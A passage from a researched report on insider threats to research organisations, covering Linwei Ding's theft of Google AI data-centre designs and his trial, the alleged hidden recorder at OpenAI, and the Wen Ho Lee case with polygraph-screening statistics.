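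The Canadian page lists more signs of a false recruiter, including a young-looking person with a senior title, a company with little history, and higher pay for "non-public information". It also warns that recruiters collect mutual contacts to make a profile look legitimate, so a shared connection on LinkedIn is much weaker evidence than a colleague's recommendation. The page advises asking for basic details about an unfamiliar company. This could expose an invented consultancy, but it would not have exposed the invitation to Nanjing, because the university was real and the FBI believed Chen was a deputy director there.

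## Linwei Ding at Google: access without a recruiter, 2022–2026

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, was a Google software engineer who copied confidential designs for the company's AI data centers while preparing for a new career in China. He already had access to the designs he took, whereas Xu had courted a GE Aviation engineer for months to get at that company's designs. The judge in Ding's case saw no indication that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge later set aside the espionage convictions.

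### What Google protected

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, and the files Ding took described how Google coordinates them. They covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the machines it builds around another company's graphics chips (GPUs), a custom network card that moves data quickly, and software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less reliant on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). None of the charges concerned model weights.

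Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs run efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this job entitled him to access confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's data centers and the AI models they ran. Google restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding's duties were broad, as Koval's had been at Oak Ridge.

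Google's buildings had guards, badge readers and cameras at most entrances. The company monitored certain data transfers on its network and logged employees' activity there, including uploads to file-sharing services. It compared badge records with login locations to catch accounts that seemed to be in two places at once, and it limited network access for employees traveling to China. Employees promised in writing to keep secrets and not to take on competing work.

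Prosecutors had a reason to describe Google's security in detail, because US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Even so, Google had far more security than most research groups could afford.

### Copying files and starting a company

Ding began uploading files to a personal account three years after he joined Google, using a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. Over the next year he transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of those pages contained the trade secrets for which the jury convicted him.

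| When | Google's files | Ding's plans in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | First upload, followed by others at intervals | |
| From June 13, 2022 | | Emails about a job at Rongshu, a start-up |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | | Stays in China, and from December meets investors for Rongshu |
| May 2023 | Last of the regular uploads (May 2) | Has founded his own company, Zhisuan, by May 30 |
| November 24, 2023 | | Presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
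| December 2023 | Uploads more files, and downloads the earlier ones to his own computer | Prepares a talent-program application |

Rongshu, a Beijing company, was developing software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. Its chief executive had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding's first upload came three weeks before the earliest email in the indictment. But the emails referred to an offer already made, so the two men had probably been talking for some time. The dates don't show whether the offer prompted the copying.

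Zhisuan planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips, which was close to Ding's work at Google. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm with a start-up program, agreed to fund it for a 7% stake. In a document he sent to Zhisuan's chat group that November, Ding cited the company's experience with Google's computing platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who attended the trial, presents the Beijing pitch as Ding's attempt to become a successful entrepreneur.

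The talent program was based in Shanghai. Chinese authorities sponsor such programs to attract people with technical expertise, and may offer them salaries, research funds or laboratory space. In the indictment, prosecutors described the programs as a way to get people doing research abroad to send it to China. After the trial, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described them more mildly, as encouraging people to come to China and contribute to its growth. One program could do both, since an experienced engineer brings their own skills as well as knowledge that belongs to an employer. An application is therefore weak evidence of theft, but an employer has good reason to ask about one, because the program may pay for work that competes with the applicant's job.

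Ding's application promised to help China achieve computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He approached the program himself, at least seven months after the main period of copying ended.

### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On December 8 he told a Google investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any nonpublic Google information. He did not mention the earlier uploads, Rongshu or Zhisuan.

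Google seems to have relied on this statement for three weeks. During that time Ding downloaded the earlier files to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. He resigned on December 26.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The indictment does not explain how Google found out. Google cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads, which had begun just over 19 months earlier. Its security staff collected his work laptop and phone on January 4, 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight.

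The uploads themselves were the best of the earlier signals because Google's logs already contained them. Spotting them in 2022 would have been difficult, since a large company's employees move huge numbers of files for good reasons. It was much easier after December 2, when Google knew whose history to examine. If Google had run its late-December search on December 8, it would presumably have found the same uploads before Ding copied the files to his own computer.

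When Google reviewed camera footage, it saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8, while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working from his office. On December 8, Ding also assured the investigator that he had no plans to leave Google.

At least one colleague therefore knew that Ding was deceiving Google about his whereabouts. Nothing in the indictment suggests that this colleague knew about the files. They may have thought they were covering for a friend on a long trip, and seen scanning his badge as a favor too small to report.

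Ding's stay of nearly five months in China the previous winter was weaker evidence. Many engineers have family abroad, and the trip would have meant little without the uploads.

### The line between theft and espionage

The Justice Department first charged Ding in March 2024, with four counts of trade-secret theft and none of espionage. Ismail Ramsey, the US attorney in San Francisco, said Ding had been "secretly working to enrich himself and two companies" in China, according to the Department of Justice. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced those charges with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

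| | Trade-secret theft | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who the thief means to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent; knowing that they will benefit is enough |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Not required |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

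Ding's lawyers argued that the espionage charge could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in 2025, ruling that the law contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. Someone can therefore commit economic espionage without meeting a foreign official. Prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. They did not have to prove that he was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* later attributed the acquittal to their failure to do so.

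Chhabria had doubts about this from the start. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he let the espionage charges go to trial but said the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious". Law360 also reported that he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

### One set of facts, two readings

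Prosecutors argued that Ding planned to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state. They pointed to presentations in which he cited national AI policies, the talent-program application, and a December 2023 company memo about selling to government agencies and universities. They also presented evidence that he intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

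Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that they were not trade secrets. Not having used, transferred or tried to sell them was no defense to the theft charges if Ding had copied trade secrets with the required intent. On January 29, 2026, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). The FBI called the verdict the first conviction on economic-espionage charges related to AI.

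Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on June 29 and rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Chhabria questioned the espionage counts because they covered thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence about government partners and customers came from September 2023 onward. At a hearing in June 2026, prosecutor Casey Boome said that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had already formed the plan in May 2022. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in the spring from what he did that autumn.

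Prosecutors also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime. That would have extended the theft into the period when Ding was seeking government business. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

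On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, ruling that no rational jury could have found the required intent or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had, by late 2023, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

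The judge's point about timing is persuasive because Zhisuan did not yet exist when Ding did most of the copying. It is less clear what would have happened if he had planned from the start to sell to the government. A government that buys a useful computing system benefits from it, and PYMNTS reports that Chhabria let the charges proceed in 2025 partly because of the memo about government customers. The scheme's clumsiness may also have helped Ding. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of an intent to benefit a foreign government.

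### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

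Xu, who was sentenced to 20 years, was an intelligence officer whose espionage convictions stood. A closer comparison for Ding is Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who stole self-driving car secrets from Google as he left for Uber. He received 18 months in a case with no foreign government involved, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020).

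Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, but as of August the Justice Department had not said whether it would.

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships connected with MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first used that February (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). The law covers foreign people and organizations that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions. The department's reasons for sanctioning MiraclePlus included its seed funding for Zhisuan (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms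 over AI theft*, 2026). For at least one of the partnerships, the sanctions block its property and ban all transactions except importing goods (Mr. Sanctions, *October 19, 2026*, 2026). Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

### Was Ding recruited?

Rongshu offered Ding a job, and he raised money for the company while Google employed him. This was insider recruitment only if Rongshu also wanted Google's secrets, and the indictment contains no example of the company asking for the files or receiving them. Rongshu was not among the five entities the State Department sanctioned.

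Ding offered investors his knowledge of Google's systems, much as a volunteer offers secrets to an embassy, but he did it to fund his own company, Zhisuan. The evidence best fits a motive of self-enrichment, which a competitor's job offer may have encouraged at the start.

Ding, unlike the GE engineer, was not misled about whom he was dealing with, so training employees to recognize a false recruiter would not have helped. Google's loss was also much the same whether the files were meant for a start-up or a government, and once outside the company they could have passed from one to the other.

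Vetting at hiring would probably have found nothing. Ding worked at Google for three years before he copied the first file, and no public evidence suggests that he was planning the theft in 2019. Google could have excluded him only by rejecting all Chinese nationals, which would also have excluded many honest engineers and would not have stopped Levandowski.

Later checks had a somewhat better chance of catching Ding. Google could have asked employees each year about outside work, including talent programs. Ding had already broken a written promise not to take on competing work, so he might well have lied, but a false answer would have given Google clear grounds to act if it learned of either company. From mid-2023, a search of Chinese business records or start-up news might have revealed Zhisuan. By then he had finished the main copying, and only a review of his file transfers could have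 caught that earlier.

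## The recording device at OpenAI: an open case from autumn 2026

US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at OpenAI. Unlike Linwei Ding, who copied files that his job at Google allowed him to open, Alfozan allegedly sought conversations he had no right to hear. He has not yet been tried, and jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

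Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. They have also described his contacts with Saudi officials, mainly to argue that he would flee if released. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

### The complaint

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026), and was an engineer on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

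On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden the device in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about September 28. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

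OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and where it came from, and had identified the employee who planted it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the statement, which does not describe the method. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI.

The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television on October 5. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the October 5 footage as showing him planting the recorder, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

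The FBI also alleges that Alfozan repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. In the days before his arrest, OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building. Investigators say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

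FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI has dismissed him. He could still get into the building on October 5, so nobody had cut off his access as soon as the recorder was found. Leaving his access in place was a risk, but it led to the footage of him at the television, which is better evidence than footage of him in a corridor. Google, by contrast, had questioned Ding before searching his past activity.

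Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They say that at least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content.

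The recorder behind the television cannot have made all of these recordings, because it was there for only about two days at the end of the month. If prosecutors are right about the dates, another device made most of them, and finding the first recorder gave OpenAI little idea of how much someone had already recorded.

Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). In October OpenAI had said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, since the files may have contained other information.

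### The Saudi contacts

In an October 18 memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail, prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal told him on WhatsApp that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", apparently agreeing. He also exchanged messages with people at the Saudi communications ministry.

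Outside OpenAI, Alfozan was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's reporting, says the firm lists a Saudi prince as another partner. CNBC reported no accusation against the prince.

The royal's attempts to "recruit" Alfozan were job offers, which is not the same as recruiting him to act inside OpenAI. A country building an AI industry has good reason to hire a national who has worked at Meta and OpenAI, and he could take the job without bringing any secrets. But someone expecting a job or an investment might also want inside information to make himself more valuable. Rongshu's offer to Ding left the same uncertainty.

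Prosecutors have not chosen between these explanations. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they wrote that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve "his own business prospects", help a foreign government, or both. They added that the investigation might lead to further serious charges.

When the case became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why winning the race for superintelligence was a matter of national security. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". The complaint does not specify what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings.

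| Status in early December 2026 | Matter |
|---|---|
| Charged | Using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications |
| Stated by prosecutors, but not charged | Contacts with a Saudi royal and a ministry; job offers; Saudi help with flights and bail; recordings that may contain trade secrets |
| Neither alleged nor shown | That Saudi Arabia asked for recordings or received any; that Alfozan joined OpenAI in order to spy; that he took model weights |

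### The defense's position

Alfozan's lawyers say he is settled in the United States. He has lived there for 15 years, studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He had a citizenship interview scheduled for November, and his lawyer William Pernik told the court that he was "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream" (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

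Prosecutors said Alfozan had been "mere days" from absconding because he held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. The defense replied that he and his wife had just had a son and planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave there. He had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the date when prosecutors say the recorder was placed. That timing weakens the suggestion that he was fleeing because of what he had done in late September. It helps him less if he was already recording meetings at the start of that month, as prosecutors now suggest.

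In November, another of Alfozan's lawyers, David Rizk, asked for his client's release. Rizk's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to assume the investigation had finished. Their statement that the recordings discuss "what may be trade secrets" does not establish that Alfozan stole any. As in Ding's case, a theft charge would also require proof of intent.

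In the arguments reported so far, the defense has addressed his ties to Saudi Arabia and whether he would flee, but not how the recorder got into the room. He does not have to explain that at any point, because the prosecution must prove its case.

### Detention, release and a request to revoke it

On October 19 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held. His wife and baby had left the country the day after his arrest, on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for, according to prosecutors. He had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia. Pernik offered about $1 million, nearly everything Alfozan owned, and said Alfozan's wife was willing to return.

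The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bail. Tse asked whether it would pay even $10 million and said the offer seemed like "a blank check". Bail discourages defendants from fleeing because they would lose money, so it has little effect if a foreign government will cover the loss.

Tse ordered Alfozan's release on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." The bond was still $1 million, but Alfozan was to put up $500,000 and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The guarantee partly addressed the judge's earlier concern, since people close to Alfozan would now lose money if he fled. He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

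The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that he had as much reason to leave as he had in October. His lawyer said he was complying with every condition. He was free on bond when the court prepared to hear the request on the afternoon of December 3.

The Saudi government's help is much better evidence that Alfozan might flee than that he spied for Saudi Arabia. By flying his family home and offering to pay his bail, the government made it easier for him to leave, but it could have done both without knowing about any recorder.

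Alfozan has already lost his job and spent more than six weeks in jail, including most of the month when his citizenship interview was due. KQED still called him an "alleged OpenAI spy" in a headline on December 3, nine days after the judge said there was no spy story. If a jury convicts him of secretly recording his employer, he will deserve some of this, but the conviction would not show that he had worked for a foreign state.

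### Conversations leave no log

The case matters to other research groups even if no government was involved, because the alleged method avoids controls designed for files. Ding's uploads left a trace in Google's logs, but a recorder that stores sound on its own memory card doesn't have to connect to the company's network. A recorder that also lets its owner listen live has to transmit, so a search for unfamiliar wireless signals might find it.

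A hidden recorder also defeats compartmentalization that relies on limiting who attends meetings. OpenAI did not let Alfozan attend meetings in the executive room, much as Groves kept technicians out of the Los Alamos colloquium. That works if people can learn what was said only by attending or by asking someone who did. With a hidden recorder, an employee can hear a meeting they were never supposed to know about and keep the exact words instead of relying on memory.

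Executives and researchers say many things aloud before anyone writes them down, such as which approach has failed, when a model might be ready, or what a government official asked for. Searching months of recordings used to be tedious, but AI transcription removes most of that work, and prosecutors say Alfozan had already used it.

An employee's pass gets them past the guards and into ordinary areas of the office. A rule about who may use a room protects it only if a lock or another person enforces the rule. Corridor cameras could show Alfozan near the conference room, but there was no camera inside, so OpenAI had no footage of anyone installing the recorder. However, cameras in meeting rooms create another record of sensitive meetings that someone could steal.

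People walk past conference rooms all day, and it is normal to ask about a room's capacity. Colleagues had little reason to find either suspicious until someone looked behind the television.

Checks at hiring would probably have supported Alfozan's application, given his degrees, his decade in Bay Area technology companies and his permanent residence. Regularly asking staff about outside work might have revealed the investment firm, if OpenAI did not already know about it. But a declared role at a venture firm is hardly evidence of eavesdropping, and it could have justified at most a conversation about conflicts of interest.

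### Unconfirmed reports

Other reports from autumn 2026 rely on anonymous officials and are much weaker evidence. Some described warnings to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others, in November, concerned a woman close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nobody has charged the woman, and Beijing denies the reports. None of this should count as a known case of insider recruitment without evidence that outsiders can check.

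## Wrong suspects: Wen Ho Lee, polygraph screening and the China Initiative

Wen Ho Lee worked at Los Alamos on computer codes for designing nuclear weapons. In 1996 he and his wife became the FBI's only suspects in a search for a Chinese spy, and in December 1999 he went to jail for nine months without a trial. He had committed a serious security violation by copying weapons files onto portable tapes. But prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and nobody has shown that he gave the tapes to anyone.

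Two official reviews cover the case in detail. They are the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) and a Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, which opens with the Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*. Both harshly criticize the investigators without treating Lee as innocent.

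### How the search narrowed to Lee

Lee was born in Taiwan in 1939, became a US citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. The FBI first noticed him in December 1982, when a wiretap recorded him calling a former employee of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory whom the bureau suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee said he thought he could find out who had informed on the man. When agents questioned Lee a year later, he denied ever trying to contact the man. He then explained that he had thought the man was in trouble for sending papers to Taiwan, which Lee did himself. Lee's papers were unclassified but stamped as not for foreign distribution. The FBI gave him a polygraph, considered his answers satisfactory and closed the case in 1984.

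In 1994 a leading Chinese weapons scientist visited Los Alamos, greeted Lee and let others know that Lee had helped China's program. Lee had never reported knowing him, although the rules required him to. The FBI opened a second inquiry.

The search for a spy began separately, in 1995, when the US government obtained a document showing that China had classified details of the W-88, one of the most advanced American warheads. The Department of Energy, which owned the weapons laboratories, asked a panel of experts what this meant. The panel found that China had definitely obtained a limited amount of information, but the department gave the FBI a broader account of what China had. Investigators then looked for one person who could have given away the warhead's design, although many more people, in many more places, could have passed on the limited information the panel had identified.

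The review team's chapter on this search, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, describes how the list of suspects shrank. The investigators looked for people at Los Alamos and Livermore who had access to W-88 information and had traveled to China or hosted Chinese visitors, and they listed 32 names. They dropped everyone at Livermore because one investigator misunderstood an answer about a date, and they dropped at least one other person at Los Alamos without giving a reason. In April 1996 an investigator wrote that it was too early to draw any conclusion about Lee and his wife, Sylvia, who also worked at the laboratory. The final report, seven weeks later, identified Lee as the only person with the opportunity, motive and access.

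The FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees two days after it received this report and investigated no one else. An FBI manager who read the report later called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

Lee was a reasonable person to investigate, as both reviews agree. But his name kept coming up partly because it had come up before, and investigators treated each mention as a further reason to suspect him. The reverse happened with Klaus Fuchs, whose earlier clearances counted in his favor each time MI5 reconsidered him. The FBI also suspended its own inquiry into Lee to wait for the Energy Department's, then accepted the department's answer, although neither agency had tested the case against him.

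### What he had copied

In 1993 and 1994 Lee gathered 19 collections of files on the design and testing of nuclear weapons. He moved them from the laboratory's classified computer system to an unclassified one accessible from the internet, and copied 17 of them onto nine portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997, while he was the FBI's main suspect. The files totaled more than 800 megabytes, which the Senate subcommittee equated to over 400,000 pages.

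Prosecutors said in court that the files contained Secret and Confidential data, but the Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information in the indictment as "not classified at the time". Either way, Lee had no authority to assemble what the subcommittee called his own weapons design library. He later said he had destroyed the tapes, and nobody has found them.

A monitoring system at Los Alamos profiled each scientist's normal computer use and flagged departures from it. It flagged Lee's copying almost immediately, in 1993. An Energy Department official who knew about the alert did not act on it or tell the FBI. The department later explained that the system flagged an average of 180 users a week, and that many scientists were moving data at the time because the computers were changing.

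Nobody could have investigated 180 people a week as possible spies. But the FBI suspected Lee from 1994 of helping China with computer codes, and agents could have asked whether the system had flagged him. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI could have searched his files at any time from 1996 to 1998, and perhaps earlier. Poor legal advice and poor communication prevented the search. Google had a similar opportunity with Linwei Ding in December 2023, when it knew whose uploads to check but waited three weeks.

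The FBI also let Lee keep his access so that he would not realize he was under investigation. That can be sensible if someone is watching, as GE and the FBI were when a GE engineer corresponded with Xu Yanjun, but nobody was watching Lee. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department that it no longer needed to keep Lee in place for the investigation, but the department did nothing for more than a year.

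### One polygraph, several readings

A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares responses to the relevant questions with responses to control questions. On December 23, 1998, the Energy Department had contractors from the security company Wackenhut give Lee a polygraph test. The department expected criticism from a congressional committee investigating Chinese espionage, and the Senate subcommittee thought this explained the timing.

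| Who assessed the December 1998 test | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Wackenhut's examiner and the manager of the test center | Lee was not deceptive |
| The Energy Department's polygraph program manager | No opinion; test him again |
| The Defense Department's polygraph institute | Could not support the passing result |
| FBI examiners | Lee failed, or the result was inconclusive |
| Michael Capps, a former head of the Defense Department's institute | No opinion |
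| Richard Keifer, a former head of the FBI's polygraph program | Inconclusive |

Keifer had earlier told CBS News that Lee's scores were "crystal clear". He later said he had meant the numbers the Wackenhut examiners had given Lee, which were high, and that CBS had quoted him out of context. When he reviewed the charts themselves, he blamed badly written questions. Lee seemed to react to the control questions as well as the relevant ones, so there was little difference between the two to measure.

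The subcommittee concluded that Lee "definitely did not pass". That conclusion is fair, but an inconclusive chart does not show that he lied about spying. FBI examiners said he failed a second test on February 10, 1999, when he already knew he was under investigation.

Passing Lee by mistake did more damage than failing him would have. The FBI nearly closed its investigation, and in January its Albuquerque office wrote a memo clearing him over the W-88. The Energy Department had meanwhile suspended his access to X Division, the weapons design group where he worked. He tried to get back in at 9:36 that evening and again at 3:31 the next morning, and made almost twenty attempts before the February test. He later told investigators that the tapes had been in his office on the day of the first test, when a search of the office would have found them.

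### Solitary confinement and a single plea

The Wall Street Journal first reported the suspected loss of W-88 secrets in January 1999, and a New York Times article revived the story on March 5. On March 7, FBI agents interrogated Lee in a way the review team called inappropriate and threatening, including references to electrocution. Los Alamos fired him the next day, and the Associated Press named him. By September the government had opened a new investigation into how China got the information, but it did not announce that Lee was apparently no longer a suspect.

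Agents arrested him on December 10 on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. At the bail hearing, a senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands, and a prosecutor warned that foreign agents might snatch Lee. Judge James Parker refused bail. The government held Lee in solitary confinement and manacled him when he left his cell.

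On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologized from the bench, telling Lee, "I believe you were terribly wronged." Parker said the executive branch had led him astray.

The government had a case for detaining Lee, since nobody knew where the tapes were and he had repeatedly lied to investigators. But it had known about the copying since March and left him at home until December without seeking to monitor his communications. After the plea, it released him with no monitoring. The Senate subcommittee thought this inconsistency raised the question of whether officials had used the harsh conditions of his detention to force a confession.

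Lee's treatment also made the truth harder to establish. The subcommittee wrote that neither the government nor Lee now had the credibility to give a definitive account. It is still unknown why he made the tapes.

### Whether ancestry was the reason

Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said publicly that investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. Both official reviews rejected his claim. *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reported that the review team's finding contradicted what others involved had said.

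The review team had reasonable evidence for its view. Lee's own conduct had drawn attention to him since 1982, and the investigators never compiled a list of only Chinese American employees. But the team also found a June 1995 plan that proposed starting with US citizens "of Chinese heritage". The plan's author called this logical because China was known to recruit ethnic Chinese. The team pointed out that nobody had carried out the plan, and that experienced counterintelligence officers shared the author's belief about recruitment.

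Even if that belief was correct, the plan's reasoning was weak. The belief was about what share of China's recruits were ethnically Chinese. To decide whom to suspect, an investigator needs to know what share of Chinese American scientists were recruits, which could be tiny even if every recruit came from that group.

A search can also focus on one group unintentionally, even when it selects people by what they have done. Scientists with relatives and former classmates in China travel there and host Chinese visitors more often than other scientists do. Eight of the 20 Livermore employees on the suspect list were born in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, one of them to American diplomatic staff. The review team did not compare this with the share among everyone who had access, so the number alone is not enough to establish or rule out bias.

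### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Lee case led to far more polygraph testing. In August 1999 the Energy Department proposed raising the number of employees subject to testing from 800 to 3,000, and that autumn Congress raised the number to 13,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). These employees were not suspects, so examiners had no particular event to ask about.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether this kind of screening works. Its committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in a laboratory, and the committee called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak". It concluded that a polygraph can distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people not trained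 to beat the test. Accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower. Even honest people are unsure how to answer a general question such as whether they have ever revealed classified information.

To illustrate this, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it said was better than the research supported. On this index, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An examiner can make the test sensitive, to catch most spies, or strict, to flag few innocent people.

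| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of those who fail who are spies | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |

Among ten spies and 9,990 innocent employees, the sensitive setting catches eight of the spies (80%) but wrongly flags about 1,600 innocent people (16%). The strict setting wrongly flags only about 39 innocent people (0.39%), but it misses eight of the ten spies.

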